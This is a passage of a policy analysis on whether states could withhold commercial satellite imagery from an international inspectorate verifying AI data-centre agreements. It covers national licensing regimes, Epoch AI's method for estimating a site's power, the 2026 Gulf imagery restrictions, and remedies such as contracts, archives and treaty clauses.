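Finland licenses ICEYE, whose radar fleet is one of the main alternatives to American imagery. Under Finland's 2018 Act on Space Activities, the economy ministry authorises satellites and can refuse activities that would conflict with national security, international obligations or foreign policy. The Act regulates the operation of satellites but does not require a check on each image and recipient, as German law does. ICEYE's foreign contracts may constrain it more than the Act does, since it sells to several armies and has reason not to upset them.

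Japan's approach is closer to Germany's. A 2016 law requires a licence from the prime minister to operate an imaging satellite above a certain resolution from Japan. It also controls the distribution of data above set levels of detail, with a lower threshold for raw data than for finished images. In general, controlled data can go only to certified handlers or specified government bodies. The prime minister can also forbid a holder of controlled data from supplying it, for a set area and period, if its use could threaten international peace or Japan's security. An inspectorate that bought ordinary finished images might avoid these controls, but one that wanted to process raw data itself would probably need certification.

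India has relied more on government policies than on a space statute. Its 2011 remote sensing policy allowed the distribution of images as fine as 1 m on equal terms but required officials to screen anything sharper. It also covered foreign satellite images distributed in India, so it could affect Indian customers of Airbus or Vantor. The Indian Space Policy of 2023 opened the sector to private companies and made IN-SPACe, a government body, responsible for authorising them.

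Israel's Defence Ministry supervises sales of military and related technology under a 2007 export-control law, which lets officials consider the buyer and the intended use. Sales by Israeli imaging companies are likely to receive similar scrutiny. Planet Labs lists two Israeli EROS C satellites that offer 30 cm images, which customers can order through UP42. Buying through a reseller is easier, but Israel still has control over the company that supplies the images. Israel might also use that control on an ally's behalf, as an official offered to do in 2001 with ImageSat's pictures of Afghanistan.

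### China's sellers and the American sanctions

China is the best source of sharp images outside the control of Western governments. Planet Labs' paper lists two Chinese sources of 30 cm images, the single satellite Beijing-3N and the Jilin-1 constellation, which it estimates has about 40 satellites. Images from both were available through Apollo Mapping, an American reseller, so Western customers have not always had to deal directly with a Chinese company.

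Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which operates China's Jilin-1 satellites, began in 2014 as a venture of the Jilin provincial government, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and private investors. Chinese operators need official approval for their satellites. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support national intelligence work, and a 2021 law lets the government control exports of data that bear on national security. Beijing could probably use these laws and its role as an investor to stop a sale, even without a law specific to satellite images.

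The Chinese government has not visibly used this influence to keep American military sites out of view. In April 2025, the US State Department accused Chang Guang of directly supporting Houthi attacks on American interests. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The company called the accusation fabricated, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the situation. The US government did not publish the images or sales records, so outsiders could not check the accusation.

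The sanctions of May 2026 on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms rest on a similar accusation about Iran. MizarVision published images of American military activity, but that does not prove the accusation, because Iran could have used the public images without MizarVision supplying them directly. China's government generally rejects American sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved.

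The sanctions affect even customers who have no connection with Iran. Planet Labs explains in its paper that American companies may not do business with anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. An American reseller could not legally supply images from a listed company, and an international body that used American banks might have trouble paying for them. An inspectorate could probably still buy from a Chinese company that was not on the list.

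Chinese companies would also be poor suppliers for some inspections. They might sell an inspectorate excellent images of an American site but none of a Chinese military site. If the inspected state were a rival of China, it would dispute the companies' images, so the inspectorate would have to check them against another source.

### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Union is negotiating a common law for space companies, but the proposal would do little to guarantee access to images. The European Commission proposed the law on 25 June 2025 to harmonise how member states authorise, register and supervise space activities, according to *EU Space Act Update*, an article by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. The Council, which represents the member governments, responded with amendments in December, and the European Parliament published its own on 3 March 2026.

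In May 2026 the Council of the European Union was still negotiating a regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities. Its progress report, *Verordnung über die Sicherheit, Resilienz und Nachhaltigkeit von Weltraumtätigkeiten in der Union* (Rat der Europäischen Union, 2026), describes rules on matters such as debris and cyberattacks, not on who may buy satellite images. National security also remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties. France and Germany are therefore likely to keep their powers over imagery even if the law passes.

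### The regimes compared

The table covers powers written specifically for satellites or their data, and general powers where a country relies on them. Most of these laws do not require a government to announce an order, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it has never intervened.

| Country | Power to stop collection | Power to stop a sale | Checks on the recipient | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
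| Germany | Limited; BAFA can temporarily ban data transmission to enforce a company's duties | Yes; sensitive requests need a permit | Yes, including the people who will handle the data | BAFA has refused some permits |
| France | Yes, at any time | Yes, by restricting the operator at any time | None in the 2008 law | SPOT images of Afghanistan in 2001, before the present law |
| Canada | Yes, by ministerial order | Yes, by order or licence condition | Through licence conditions | None publicly known |
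| Finland | Through the satellite's authorisation | No specific power in the space law | None in the space law | None publicly known |
| Japan | Through the satellite's licence | Yes, for controlled data | Yes, for controlled data | None publicly known |
| India | Through authorisation | Yes; the 2011 policy required screening of images finer than 1 m | Yes, for those images | No specific order publicly known |
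| Israel | Probably, through defence supervision | Probably, through export controls | Probably, as part of an export review | None publicly known; an official offered to limit sales in 2001 |
| China | Through approvals and state ownership | Probably, through data-export controls and state influence | Unclear | None publicly known; companies kept selling during the 2026 war |

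## Could a state block imagery of AI data centres?

A state could probably delay an inspectorate's pictures of an AI data centre or lower their resolution. It would need help from other governments, or a regional blackout like the one in 2026, to block every sharp picture until the building was complete. That blackout covered several large AI building sites in the Gulf. The most detailed public record of the biggest site has no sharp image from after November 2025, though the blackout may not be the reason.

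### What a picture shows

An AI data centre is fairly easy to recognise from above once somebody knows where to look, because so much of its equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, in which the non-profit research institute explains how it tracks these sites, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
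- **Backup generators:** rows of long boxes beside the building, usually running on diesel.
- **A substation:** in the United States, a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it is often indoors.

An analyst can make out such features at a resolution of 50 cm, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the small fans on an air-cooled unit requires 30 cm or better. The free 10 m images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites can show cleared land and new roofs.

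Satellite images show the inside of a data centre best before the roof is built. The foundations can show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install, which helps in estimating capacity. At a data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, the foundations were still incomplete on 3 April 2025 and the roof was well advanced by 13 November, so inspectors would have had a few months to get images of the interior.

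Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips but thinks images are good enough to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

The type of chip matters because two sites with the same power supply can differ greatly in computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The figures in its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* work out to about 1,240 H100-equivalents for each megawatt that the Texas site's computers can draw. Those in its *Huawei Horinger* work out to about 480 for a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's chips presumably do less computing per watt, and Epoch AI also assumes, based on a reported occupancy rate, that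 about a quarter of the site's racks are empty. An agreement that limited computing capacity would therefore need evidence about chips as well as images.

Images can sometimes show that a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI saw coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which suggest that the blades were turning, and what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers. These signs suggest that the building was giving off heat, but they don't show whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

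### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI orders most of its high-resolution satellite images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus through a reseller, SkyWatch. It also uses aerial photographs from Vexcel, occasional drone pictures, and free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

The calculation starts with the cooling equipment, because a data centre must remove about as much heat as the electricity it uses. It works as follows:

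1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
3. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", since some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the most electricity that the computers can draw.
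4. They multiply the IT power by 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google, or usually 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility.
5. They compare the result with permits, company statements and any information about the chips.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using standard conversions.

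Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. A separate analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site estimated at 400 MW could therefore easily have an IT power anywhere from 286 to 560 MW. If an agreement required states to declare every site above 500 MW, inspectors could not tell from the images alone whether this site had to be declared.

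Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not yet cover the standard Amazon building, which has no obvious fans outside.

The Abilene site shows how images and documents work together. It has eight buildings, each with an estimated 103 MW of IT power.

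| Date | What Epoch AI concluded | Main evidence | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing began | Satellite images | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 fully in operation | Image of the finished building, with neatly parked cars; company announcement | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 in operation | State building filing; image from January | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation | Image from March; a statement by Oracle, which owns the chips | 412 MW |
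| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 in operation | Oracle's call with investors | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation | Pace of the earlier buildings | 824 MW |

Estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, range from 139 to 190 MW across six sources. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It lists only five high-resolution satellite images of the site, the latest from 27 July 2026. It took the later dates from Oracle and its own projection. Without Oracle's statements, Epoch AI would have known that the last four buildings had roofs in July but not when their computers started.

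### What verification proposals ask of satellites

An inspectorate would want images to find data centres that a state has hidden and to check those it has declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes looking for undeclared sites with visual, infrared and other sensors, partly because this requires no access on the ground. For checking declared sites, it cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example.

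The same proposal suggests that states promise not to interfere with remote sensing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. START protected the satellites that each side operated itself, so a similar promise might not stop a government from asking a company to turn down an inspectorate's order for images.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on access. They find that many of the ideal technical verification tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Losing an image of a declared data centre matters little if inspectors can enter it, but losing one that would have revealed an undeclared site matters much more.

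Finding an AI data centre is hard even when images are plentiful. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centres without already knowing roughly where they are. Epoch AI found one after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts searched the county on Google Earth, noticed a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

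Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 78%. So the most detailed public database probably misses about half the total, and blocked imagery can explain very little of that gap.

Satellite images have already helped check builders' claims. Khazna, the company building the Ajman data centre, announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. The image from 3 April shows large stretches of bare ground where the building should have been, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also moved the expected completion from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026. Based on the images, the later date looks much more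 realistic.

### Testing the argument that an inspectorate is exposed

The argument that states could cut off an AI inspectorate has five premises:

- Inspectors need recent, sharp images.
- Every company that sells them has a licensing state.
- Some licensing states have data centres that the inspectorate would want to check.
- Those states have the power to interfere with sales.
- They would have a motive to use it.

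Inspectors need only a few sharp images, and these can be weeks old. Free Sentinel-2 images would show that a large site was growing. To count the fans on its cooling units, inspectors would need a resolution of about 30 cm, but perhaps only one such image every few months, judging by Epoch AI's record at Abilene.

Every seller of satellite images has a licensing state, because the Outer Space Treaty requires one. An inspectorate can use aircraft or drones instead, but it usually needs permission from the state below. In Memphis, Tennessee, local campaigners used aerial photographs from April 2025 to show that xAI's Colossus data centre had 35 gas turbines, while the company had permits for 15. But a government that wanted to hide a site could close the airspace above it.

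Licensing states and inspected states also overlap. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI lists are all American, and so are Vantor and Planet. China has its own imaging companies and AI data centres. Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch AI covered earlier in 2026 were Chinese, but Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to how much China is building. An agreement on AI that left out either country would achieve little.

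Governments have strong powers to restrict imagery from their own companies but little power over foreign ones. France can restrict its operators at any time, and the United States can order some of its companies to withhold imagery and ask any of them to. Neither can give orders to a company the other has licensed. To stop an inspectorate from getting any sharp image of a site, a government would have to persuade its own companies, its allies' companies and probably its rivals' companies to withhold them.

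A state's motive is the least certain part of the argument. Epoch AI has a sharp image of Abilene from July 2026, which suggests that the US government was not restricting images of that site even while it was asking companies to withhold images of the Middle East. But no agreement limits AI data centres yet, so no state has a violation to hide. Under such an agreement, a state might want to conceal an undeclared site, protect a data centre that does military work, or put pressure on the inspectorate in an unrelated dispute.

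States would also have a reason not to block imagery. If the United States stopped American companies from supplying images of American sites, China could do the same for its own sites, and both would lose confidence in an agreement they had presumably signed to watch each other. That risk would deter a government that wants the agreement to last more than one that is preparing to break it.

The argument shows that a state could plausibly limit or delay images, or lower their resolution, especially if they come from its own companies, but not that it could stop them all.

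### Which government could stop which picture

The table shows, for each combination of seller and site, which government could most easily stop the sale and why it might. The reasons are judgements based on alliances and past behaviour. The Gulf state in the table is the UAE. Pérez Molina (2026), in *The UAE Is Building its AI satellite constellation*, reports that the Emirati company Marlan Space is investing $1 billion with Loft Orbital in 50 satellites that process their observations in orbit. The last row is a forecast because this fleet is only planned.

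| Seller's country | Site in the United States | Site in China | Site in France | Site in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Washington, to protect military work or hide a breach | Washington, but it usually wants the site watched | Washington, if Paris asked | Washington, to protect its forces or a partner |
| **China** | Beijing, perhaps as part of a bargain | Beijing, to protect military work or hide a breach | Beijing, but with little reason | Beijing, if Abu Dhabi asked |
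| **France** | Paris, if Washington asked | Paris, perhaps under pressure over trade | Paris, to protect its own defence | Paris, to protect French forces there or please a partner |
| **UAE (planned)** | Abu Dhabi, because it wants American chips | Abu Dhabi, to stay on good terms with Beijing | Abu Dhabi, to please a partner | Abu Dhabi, to protect the site or hide a delay |

Chinese data centres seem easier to monitor than American ones. The US and French governments license most of the companies that sell high-resolution optical images in the West, and neither has much reason to stop an inspectorate from looking at China. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Huawei's Horinger site, the latest from August 2026, compared with five of Abilene.

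If the site were American, Vantor and Planet might stop supplying the inspectorate with images at the US government's request, and Airbus might do the same if the French government agreed to help. Chinese companies would probably still sell images, but the United States would dispute them, and American sanctions could complicate the purchase. If an agreement relied only on Western sellers, China could fairly complain that it was being watched more closely than the United States, and might refuse to join.

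The UAE has useful friends in all three of the other countries, so it might get help from each. In 2026 not all of them helped, since Chinese companies and Airbus kept selling imagery. The Gulf states couldn't have filled the gap left by American companies with their own satellites, and Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, argues that their steps since then still fall short.

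### Delays compared with construction time

The effect of a delay depends on how long a data centre takes to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The first building at Abilene took 483 days.

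| Restriction | Share of a one-year build | Share of a two-year build | Share of the first Abilene building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days (Planet, 6 March 2026) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 14 days (Planet, 9 March 2026) | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 30 days (Planet, Gaza, before 2026) | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 268 days (9 March to 2 December 2026) | 73% | 37% | 55% |

The 30-day delay comes from TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours*. The last row shows a worst case, which assumes that Planet's indefinite hold applied in full to one site until the latest reports in December. Planet had relaxed at least some of its restrictions by then.

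A 14-day delay would hardly matter for fixed equipment such as cooling units. Inspectors might be late to notice equipment being delivered or fans starting to turn, but an agreement that depended on detecting a site within two weeks would need inspectors on the ground anyway.

An indefinite hold is far more serious. Suppose one had begun at Abilene on 26 September 2025, when one building was operating, and had lasted 268 days. By the end, the site's IT power would have grown from 103 to 412 MW. If the agreement had set a limit of 300 MW, inspectors relying on images would have discovered the breach only after the computers were running.

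Much of the evidence would survive the hold. When sales resumed, inspectors could still count the cooling units and generators on the finished site, and the company could release any images its satellites had taken during the hold. But inspectors would have lost the chance to object during construction, and perhaps the view of the foundations if nobody had photographed them in time. They would also have missed whatever the computers did in the meantime.

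### The Gulf sites inside the restricted area

Planet's restrictions in 2026 covered the Gulf states, as Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) reports. That term would normally include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where several large AI projects were under construction:

- **Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi:** a project for OpenAI with a planned 1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimated that the first 200 MW would start in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028.
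- **Khazna's sites in the UAE:** the 100 MW Ajman data centre, due in December 2026, and two others, AUH4 and AUH8, due in August and December, according to the trade publication Capacity.
- **Humain's data centre in Dammam:** a project of Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, due in the second quarter of 2026 according to Baxtel's *Humain*.

The timing was especially unlucky for anyone following Humain. In February, the company announced that racks of AI chips had arrived at one of its sites (Oladimeji, 2026, *Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development*). Planet's first delay began within weeks, and its indefinite hold began in April, when the Dammam site was due to start up.

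Epoch AI's entries show how recently it had looked at Stargate UAE compared with three sites outside the region. Its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives the figures for the second Stargate site in Texas.

| Site | Entry updated | Latest sharp image listed | Age of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 23 November 2026 | 16 November 2025 | 372 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1 November 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 97 days |
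| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 8 July 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 86 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 6 November 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 78 days |

The image of Stargate UAE was about four times as old as the others. It shows two partly constructed buildings, five months after land clearing began. Everything Epoch AI reports about the site after the date of the image is a projection, based partly on the progress of other data centres, including the one in Ajman. A new image would have been particularly valuable in late November, when Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to start operating within days.

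Epoch AI gives no reason for the gap, and the American restrictions may not be the cause. The image was already 110 days old when Planet announced its first delay, so Epoch AI had not been checking this site often even when it could. It also buys from Airbus, which was still selling at least some images of the region. Epoch AI may have tried to buy a new image and failed, or it may have spent its money on larger sites that were already running.

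Free images probably let observers follow the outlines of these projects throughout. Kelevitch writes that Washington Post reporters used Sentinel-2 images to check 109 of Iran's pictures of war damage. A data hall 200 m long spans 20 Sentinel-2 pixels, so it should be easier to see than much of that damage. The Federation of American Scientists used a Sentinel-2 image from November 2025 to follow the roof at Ajman.

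The restrictions therefore probably didn't hide whether the Gulf sites were growing, but they made it harder to get the sharp images that show how much cooling equipment a site has. Epoch AI lists the cooling at Stargate UAE as unknown, but it also lists the cooling at Shackelford as unknown, even though it had an image of that site from April 2026.

### Suspicion and paper records

A blackout would, however, draw attention to whatever it covered. If Vantor and Airbus both refused to photograph one industrial estate in Ohio, the inspectorate would have a good reason to demand a visit. Journalists and rival intelligence agencies would probably look more closely at the site too. A state with a secret data centre might be wiser to allow the images and hope that nobody noticed the building.

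This is a good argument against hiding one site, but it is weak against a regional blackout. In 2026, companies withheld images of whole countries because of a war, which incidentally hid the AI sites there. A state that wanted to hide a data centre's construction could use such a restriction, or ask for a larger one than security required, without singling out the site.

Documents can also help when an image is missing. American data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits often list the number of generators and their power. Companies, utilities and grid operators publish information too. In Memphis, the local utility announced that the Colossus site was receiving 150 MW, with another 150 MW to follow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also suggests monitoring electricity use and studying customs records of chip shipments.

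These records also have weaknesses. Permits describe plans, which can change, and the backup generators at the largest AI sites increasingly cover only part of the load. A data centre with its own gas turbines may take little electricity from the grid. Epoch AI adds that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so an electricity bill would tend to understate a site's capacity.

Documents are also scarcest in some of the places where images are most at risk. At Abilene, Epoch AI could use regulatory filings, company reports and drone pictures. For Stargate UAE, it lists only satellite images, company disclosures and the availability of chips. Site locations also became harder to find during the war. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* says the directory now shows addresses and coordinates in some Middle Eastern countries only to subscribers, because of the geopolitical situation.

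Customs records may be the best substitute for imagery in the Gulf, because they cover the chips themselves. The UAE's most advanced chips come from American companies and need American export approval, so the US government should know roughly how many have arrived. If it were willing to share that number, an inspectorate could compare it with the number the UAE declared.

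## Ways to make an inspectorate less dependent on licensing states

An inspectorate could get through most short interruptions cheaply by storing images before a crisis and buying from companies in several countries. A long restriction supported by several allied governments would be much harder to get around. The inspectorate would need a willing supplier outside the alliance, a treaty that its members obeyed, or satellites of its own.

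### Contracts

Ordinary sales terms suit a customer who can live with an occasional refusal. An inspectorate would want a stronger contract, with terms like these:

- The company takes a fixed number of images a month, or reserves a share of its satellites' time, so that other orders cannot displace the inspectorate's.
- The company may refuse an order only because of a technical failure or a binding legal order. A government's request is not enough.
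- If the company refuses or delays an image, it tells the inspectorate within two days and says whether a government asked it to.
- The inspectorate may keep the images permanently on its own computers and show them to every state in the agreement.
- If the law stops the company from delivering an image but not from taking it, the company takes it anyway and delivers it when the restriction ends.
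- The company pays a penalty for each image it wrongly withholds.

Reserved capacity protects against exclusive purchases and priority orders, because a government would have to get the company to break its promise or buy out the inspectorate's share. The limits on refusal protect against a company voluntarily withholding images. Under such a contract, Planet would have been in breach if it had agreed to the American request of April 2026.

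One image a month of each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $360,000 a year, at $300 an image. Reserved satellite capacity costs far more. Planet sold a foreign defence customer a share of its capacity for a year in a deal worth at least $10 million.

The penalty is the hardest term to get right. If the company only had to refund the price, withholding a year of monthly images of one site would cost it $3,600. By comparison, BlackSky earned $45.8 million from the US federal government in 2025. A penalty large enough to matter against that revenue would run to millions of dollars, and few companies would accept it from a small customer. The duty to give notice may be more useful, because the inspectorate would learn when an official had quietly phoned the company and could then complain.

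No contract can override a licence condition. Once the licensing state orders a company to stop, delivering the image is illegal, and courts generally excuse companies from promises the law forbids them to keep. The contract could still require the company to pay compensation, but the inspectorate would not get the image. Choosing a neutral country's courts wouldn't help much either, because a judge in Geneva could award damages but could hardly make an American company break American law.

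### Stored images

Images the inspectorate already holds are much safer from government control than images it still has to order. An American directive binds the licensed company and can stop it from delivering images, but the rule gives officials no power to recall copies from a customer's own computers abroad. An inspectorate with a direct-access station should keep its archive somewhere else, because American officials can demand access to the station while a directive is in force.

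An inspectorate could build a baseline archive with one sharp image of each of Epoch AI's 99 sites for only about $30,000, and updating them all every three months would cost about $120,000 a year. It would have to buy the images promptly, because a seller can withhold images it has already taken, as Planet did in April 2026.

Images of sites under construction are the most useful to store, because a roof will soon hide the foundations. The inspectorate should also photograph finished sites, including the empty land around them where the owner might expand. When a blackout ended, analysts could compare new images with the old ones to see how much the owner had built in between, though they could not tell in which month a building had started to operate.

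Stored images of known sites are little help with sites that nobody knew about. For those, the inspectorate would need images of whole regions, such as the 3 m images that Planet's Dove satellites take of nearly all land. These would be easy to store. The UAE covers about 84,000 km², so a complete 3 m image in four colours would take up about 75 gigabytes before compression and fit on a cheap memory card. The price of the images could be a bigger obstacle, as could a contract that let the inspectorate view the archive but not copy it.

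A baseline also goes out of date. The first building at Abilene took 483 days, so after a blackout of that length, the inspectorate's archive could show a bare field where a working data centre now stands.

### Free public images

The EU's Copernicus programme and the US government's Landsat satellites routinely photograph most of the world's land and release the images for free. Copernicus's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over a place about every five days, and the current pair of Landsat satellites about every eight. The table shows how much detail they record of a 200 by 100 m data hall and a 10 by 3 m backup generator.

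| Satellite | Ground sample distance | Pixels on the hall | Pixels on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat, colour | 30 m | 22 | 0.03 |
| Landsat, black and white | 15 m | 89 | 0.1 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 200 | 0.3 |
| Vantor or Airbus | 0.3 m | 222,000 | 333 |

Landsat shows large construction projects less clearly than Sentinel-2 does, and may miss a small building. With either, the inspectorate could tell that a site had doubled in area but not whether its power had doubled.

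Comparing radar images from different dates could also help inspectors find large new buildings, even under cloud. According to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), a research group at Oregon State University made a similar comparison with Sentinel-1 radar data to estimate earthquake damage to buildings in Venezuela. The Economist used the same method to check destruction in Ukraine.

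Joseph Clark of The Economist says careful analysis of Copernicus images can sometimes provide information equivalent to that from sharper commercial images, and that Copernicus takes images more often. The first claim is plausible for damage across a whole town, where analysts look for changes over a large area, but Copernicus images aren't sharp enough for counting the fans on a cooling unit. On frequency, Planet's Doves photograph most places more often than Copernicus does.

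Free images are a good defence against all four ways of interfering with a sale, because the inspectorate does not have to buy anything. It places no order, so it does not reveal which site interests it, and no company can refuse it. The governments that own the satellites could restrict the data or stop paying for the satellites, as the Trump administration has done with the next Landsat. But researchers, farmers and newspapers around the world would notice if the EU withheld images of a region, and the inspectorate could keep its own copies of everything released before then.

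### Several licensing states

An inspectorate with three suppliers loses an image only if all three refuse to provide it. Whether that makes the inspectorate safe depends on why they would refuse.

Suppose an inspectorate's suppliers are licensed by three different states, and each state blocks one order in five. If the states decide independently, all three block the same order in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

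The three states might instead be allies, and a shared cause, such as a war in which they all have troops, might make all of them block the same 15% of orders. If each state still blocks 20% of orders in total, it must block about 5.9% (0.05 ÷ 0.85) of the remaining orders for reasons of its own. All three would then block 15% of orders because of the shared cause and only about another 0.02% (0.85 × 0.059³) by coincidence. The inspectorate would lose about one image in seven instead of one in 125.

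The next table extends the example to other groups of suppliers. The outsider in the last two rows decides independently of the allies.

| Licensing states | Chance that all of them block |
|---|---|
| One state | 20% |
| Three independent states | 0.8% |
| Three allies | 15% |
| Ten allies | 15% |
| Three allies and an outsider that blocks 20% of orders | 3% |
| Three allies and an outsider that blocks 50% of orders | 7.5% |

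Adding seven more suppliers from allied states barely reduces the risk of being refused imagery, because the same cause would stop them all. One supplier from outside that group halves the risk, even if it refuses half of the inspectorate's orders. The inspectorate should therefore count the groups of governments that would act together, rather than the companies it can buy from.

The percentages are invented, and there are too few known cases to estimate the real ones. In those cases, allies have sometimes, but not always, restricted images together. France restricted SPOT's images of Afghanistan in October 2001, when the Pentagon bought Ikonos's. In 2026 Airbus kept selling to journalists after Planet and Vantor had restricted their images. Companies in different countries can also restrict images together because they share a customer, so a foreign company with large American contracts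 may be less independent than its licence suggests.

For images of a site in China, the inspectorate can already use American and European companies, which are outside China's control. The obvious outside supplier for a site in the United States is a Chinese company, but the United States would dispute its images. The inspectorate could reduce this problem by checking them against free images, such as those from Sentinel-2. If a Chinese image showed a new hall, a block of changed pixels should appear in the Sentinel-2 image from the same week. That would confirm the building but not the equipment beside it. The inspectorate could also regularly order images of the same uncontested site from Chinese and American companies, to gather evidence that both were reliable.

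Monthly images of 99 sites from each of three companies would cost a little over $1 million a year at $300 per image. American sanctions are a bigger obstacle than price, because they could make it hard to pay a Chinese seller.

### A treaty duty not to interfere

States have promised before not to obstruct each other's satellites. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) on missile defences, usually called the ABM Treaty. On the same day they signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for up to five years. Both contain the same three promises:

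- Each side will check the other's compliance with its "national technical means of verification", meaning its own monitoring satellites and sensors, in line with international law.
- Neither side will interfere with the other's technical means.
- Neither side will use deliberate concealment to impede this checking, though neither has to change its current construction practices.

The last promise mattered for submarines, which a shipyard can hide under a cover. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed that the promise applied to submarines being fitted out or in their berths. A similar promise for data centres would allow an ordinary roof but forbid a canopy put up to hide the foundations.

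Like the later promise in START, these clauses protect only the other side's own satellites, not an inspectorate's purchases from a company.

A new clause would have to cover the sale itself. In plain words, it could read:

1. No member may stop, delay, blur or limit images that the inspectorate orders of any place the agreement covers, or cause anyone else to do so.
2. This applies to laws, licence conditions, export controls, sanctions, exclusive purchases and priority orders. It applies equally to requests, advice, threats and rewards, whether an official makes them in writing, by phone or through another government.
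3. Each member must exempt the inspectorate in its imaging licences before the agreement takes effect.
4. A member may ask for a delay of up to 14 days for a named site in an area of active fighting. It must ask the inspectorate in writing, not the company. The company takes the images in the meantime and delivers them afterwards.
5. Companies may tell the inspectorate about any official who contacts them about its orders. No member may forbid this or punish a company for it.
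6. If a member's companies fail to deliver images of a site for 30 days, for reasons other than weather or breakdowns, the member must provide equivalent images. If the site is on its own territory, it must also admit inspectors. Nobody has to prove that the member interfered.
7. No member may hide a site from satellites by unusual means.

The second paragraph is the most important, because a clause that prohibited only legal orders would have allowed the American requests and pressure that Euronews and Abdel-Ghani describe.

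Informal requests are hard to prove, however. A company can always say that it acted on its own judgement, and a call from an official may leave no trace. The sixth paragraph therefore depends on whether the images arrive. This gives a member a reason to keep its companies supplying the inspectorate, even if they decided on their own to withhold images. But a member could also have to open a data centre because a private company had changed its policy, and governments would probably resist that.

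Reporting interference has some precedent. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) describes rules for an international satellite system that scientists drew up at a meeting in Versailles in 1982. The system's operator would have to be ready to tell the UN Secretary-General about any outside interference, and would give any state shown in an image the same data as everyone else.

The inspectorate would also need somewhere to take disputes. The ABM Treaty set up a joint commission to handle them, including cases of "unintended interference" with technical means. The regional blackout of 2026 would have been such a case, since it covered AI building sites in the Gulf, apparently by accident.

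This remedy costs little, but it asks governments to give up a power they have just found useful. It also binds only the states that sign, and they can leave. Both 1972 agreements allowed a party to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 and left in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a short history on the website Atomic Archive. The treaty's promise not to interfere ended at the same time. Six months is long enough to archive sharp images of every known site, but less than half the time it took to complete the first building at Abilene.

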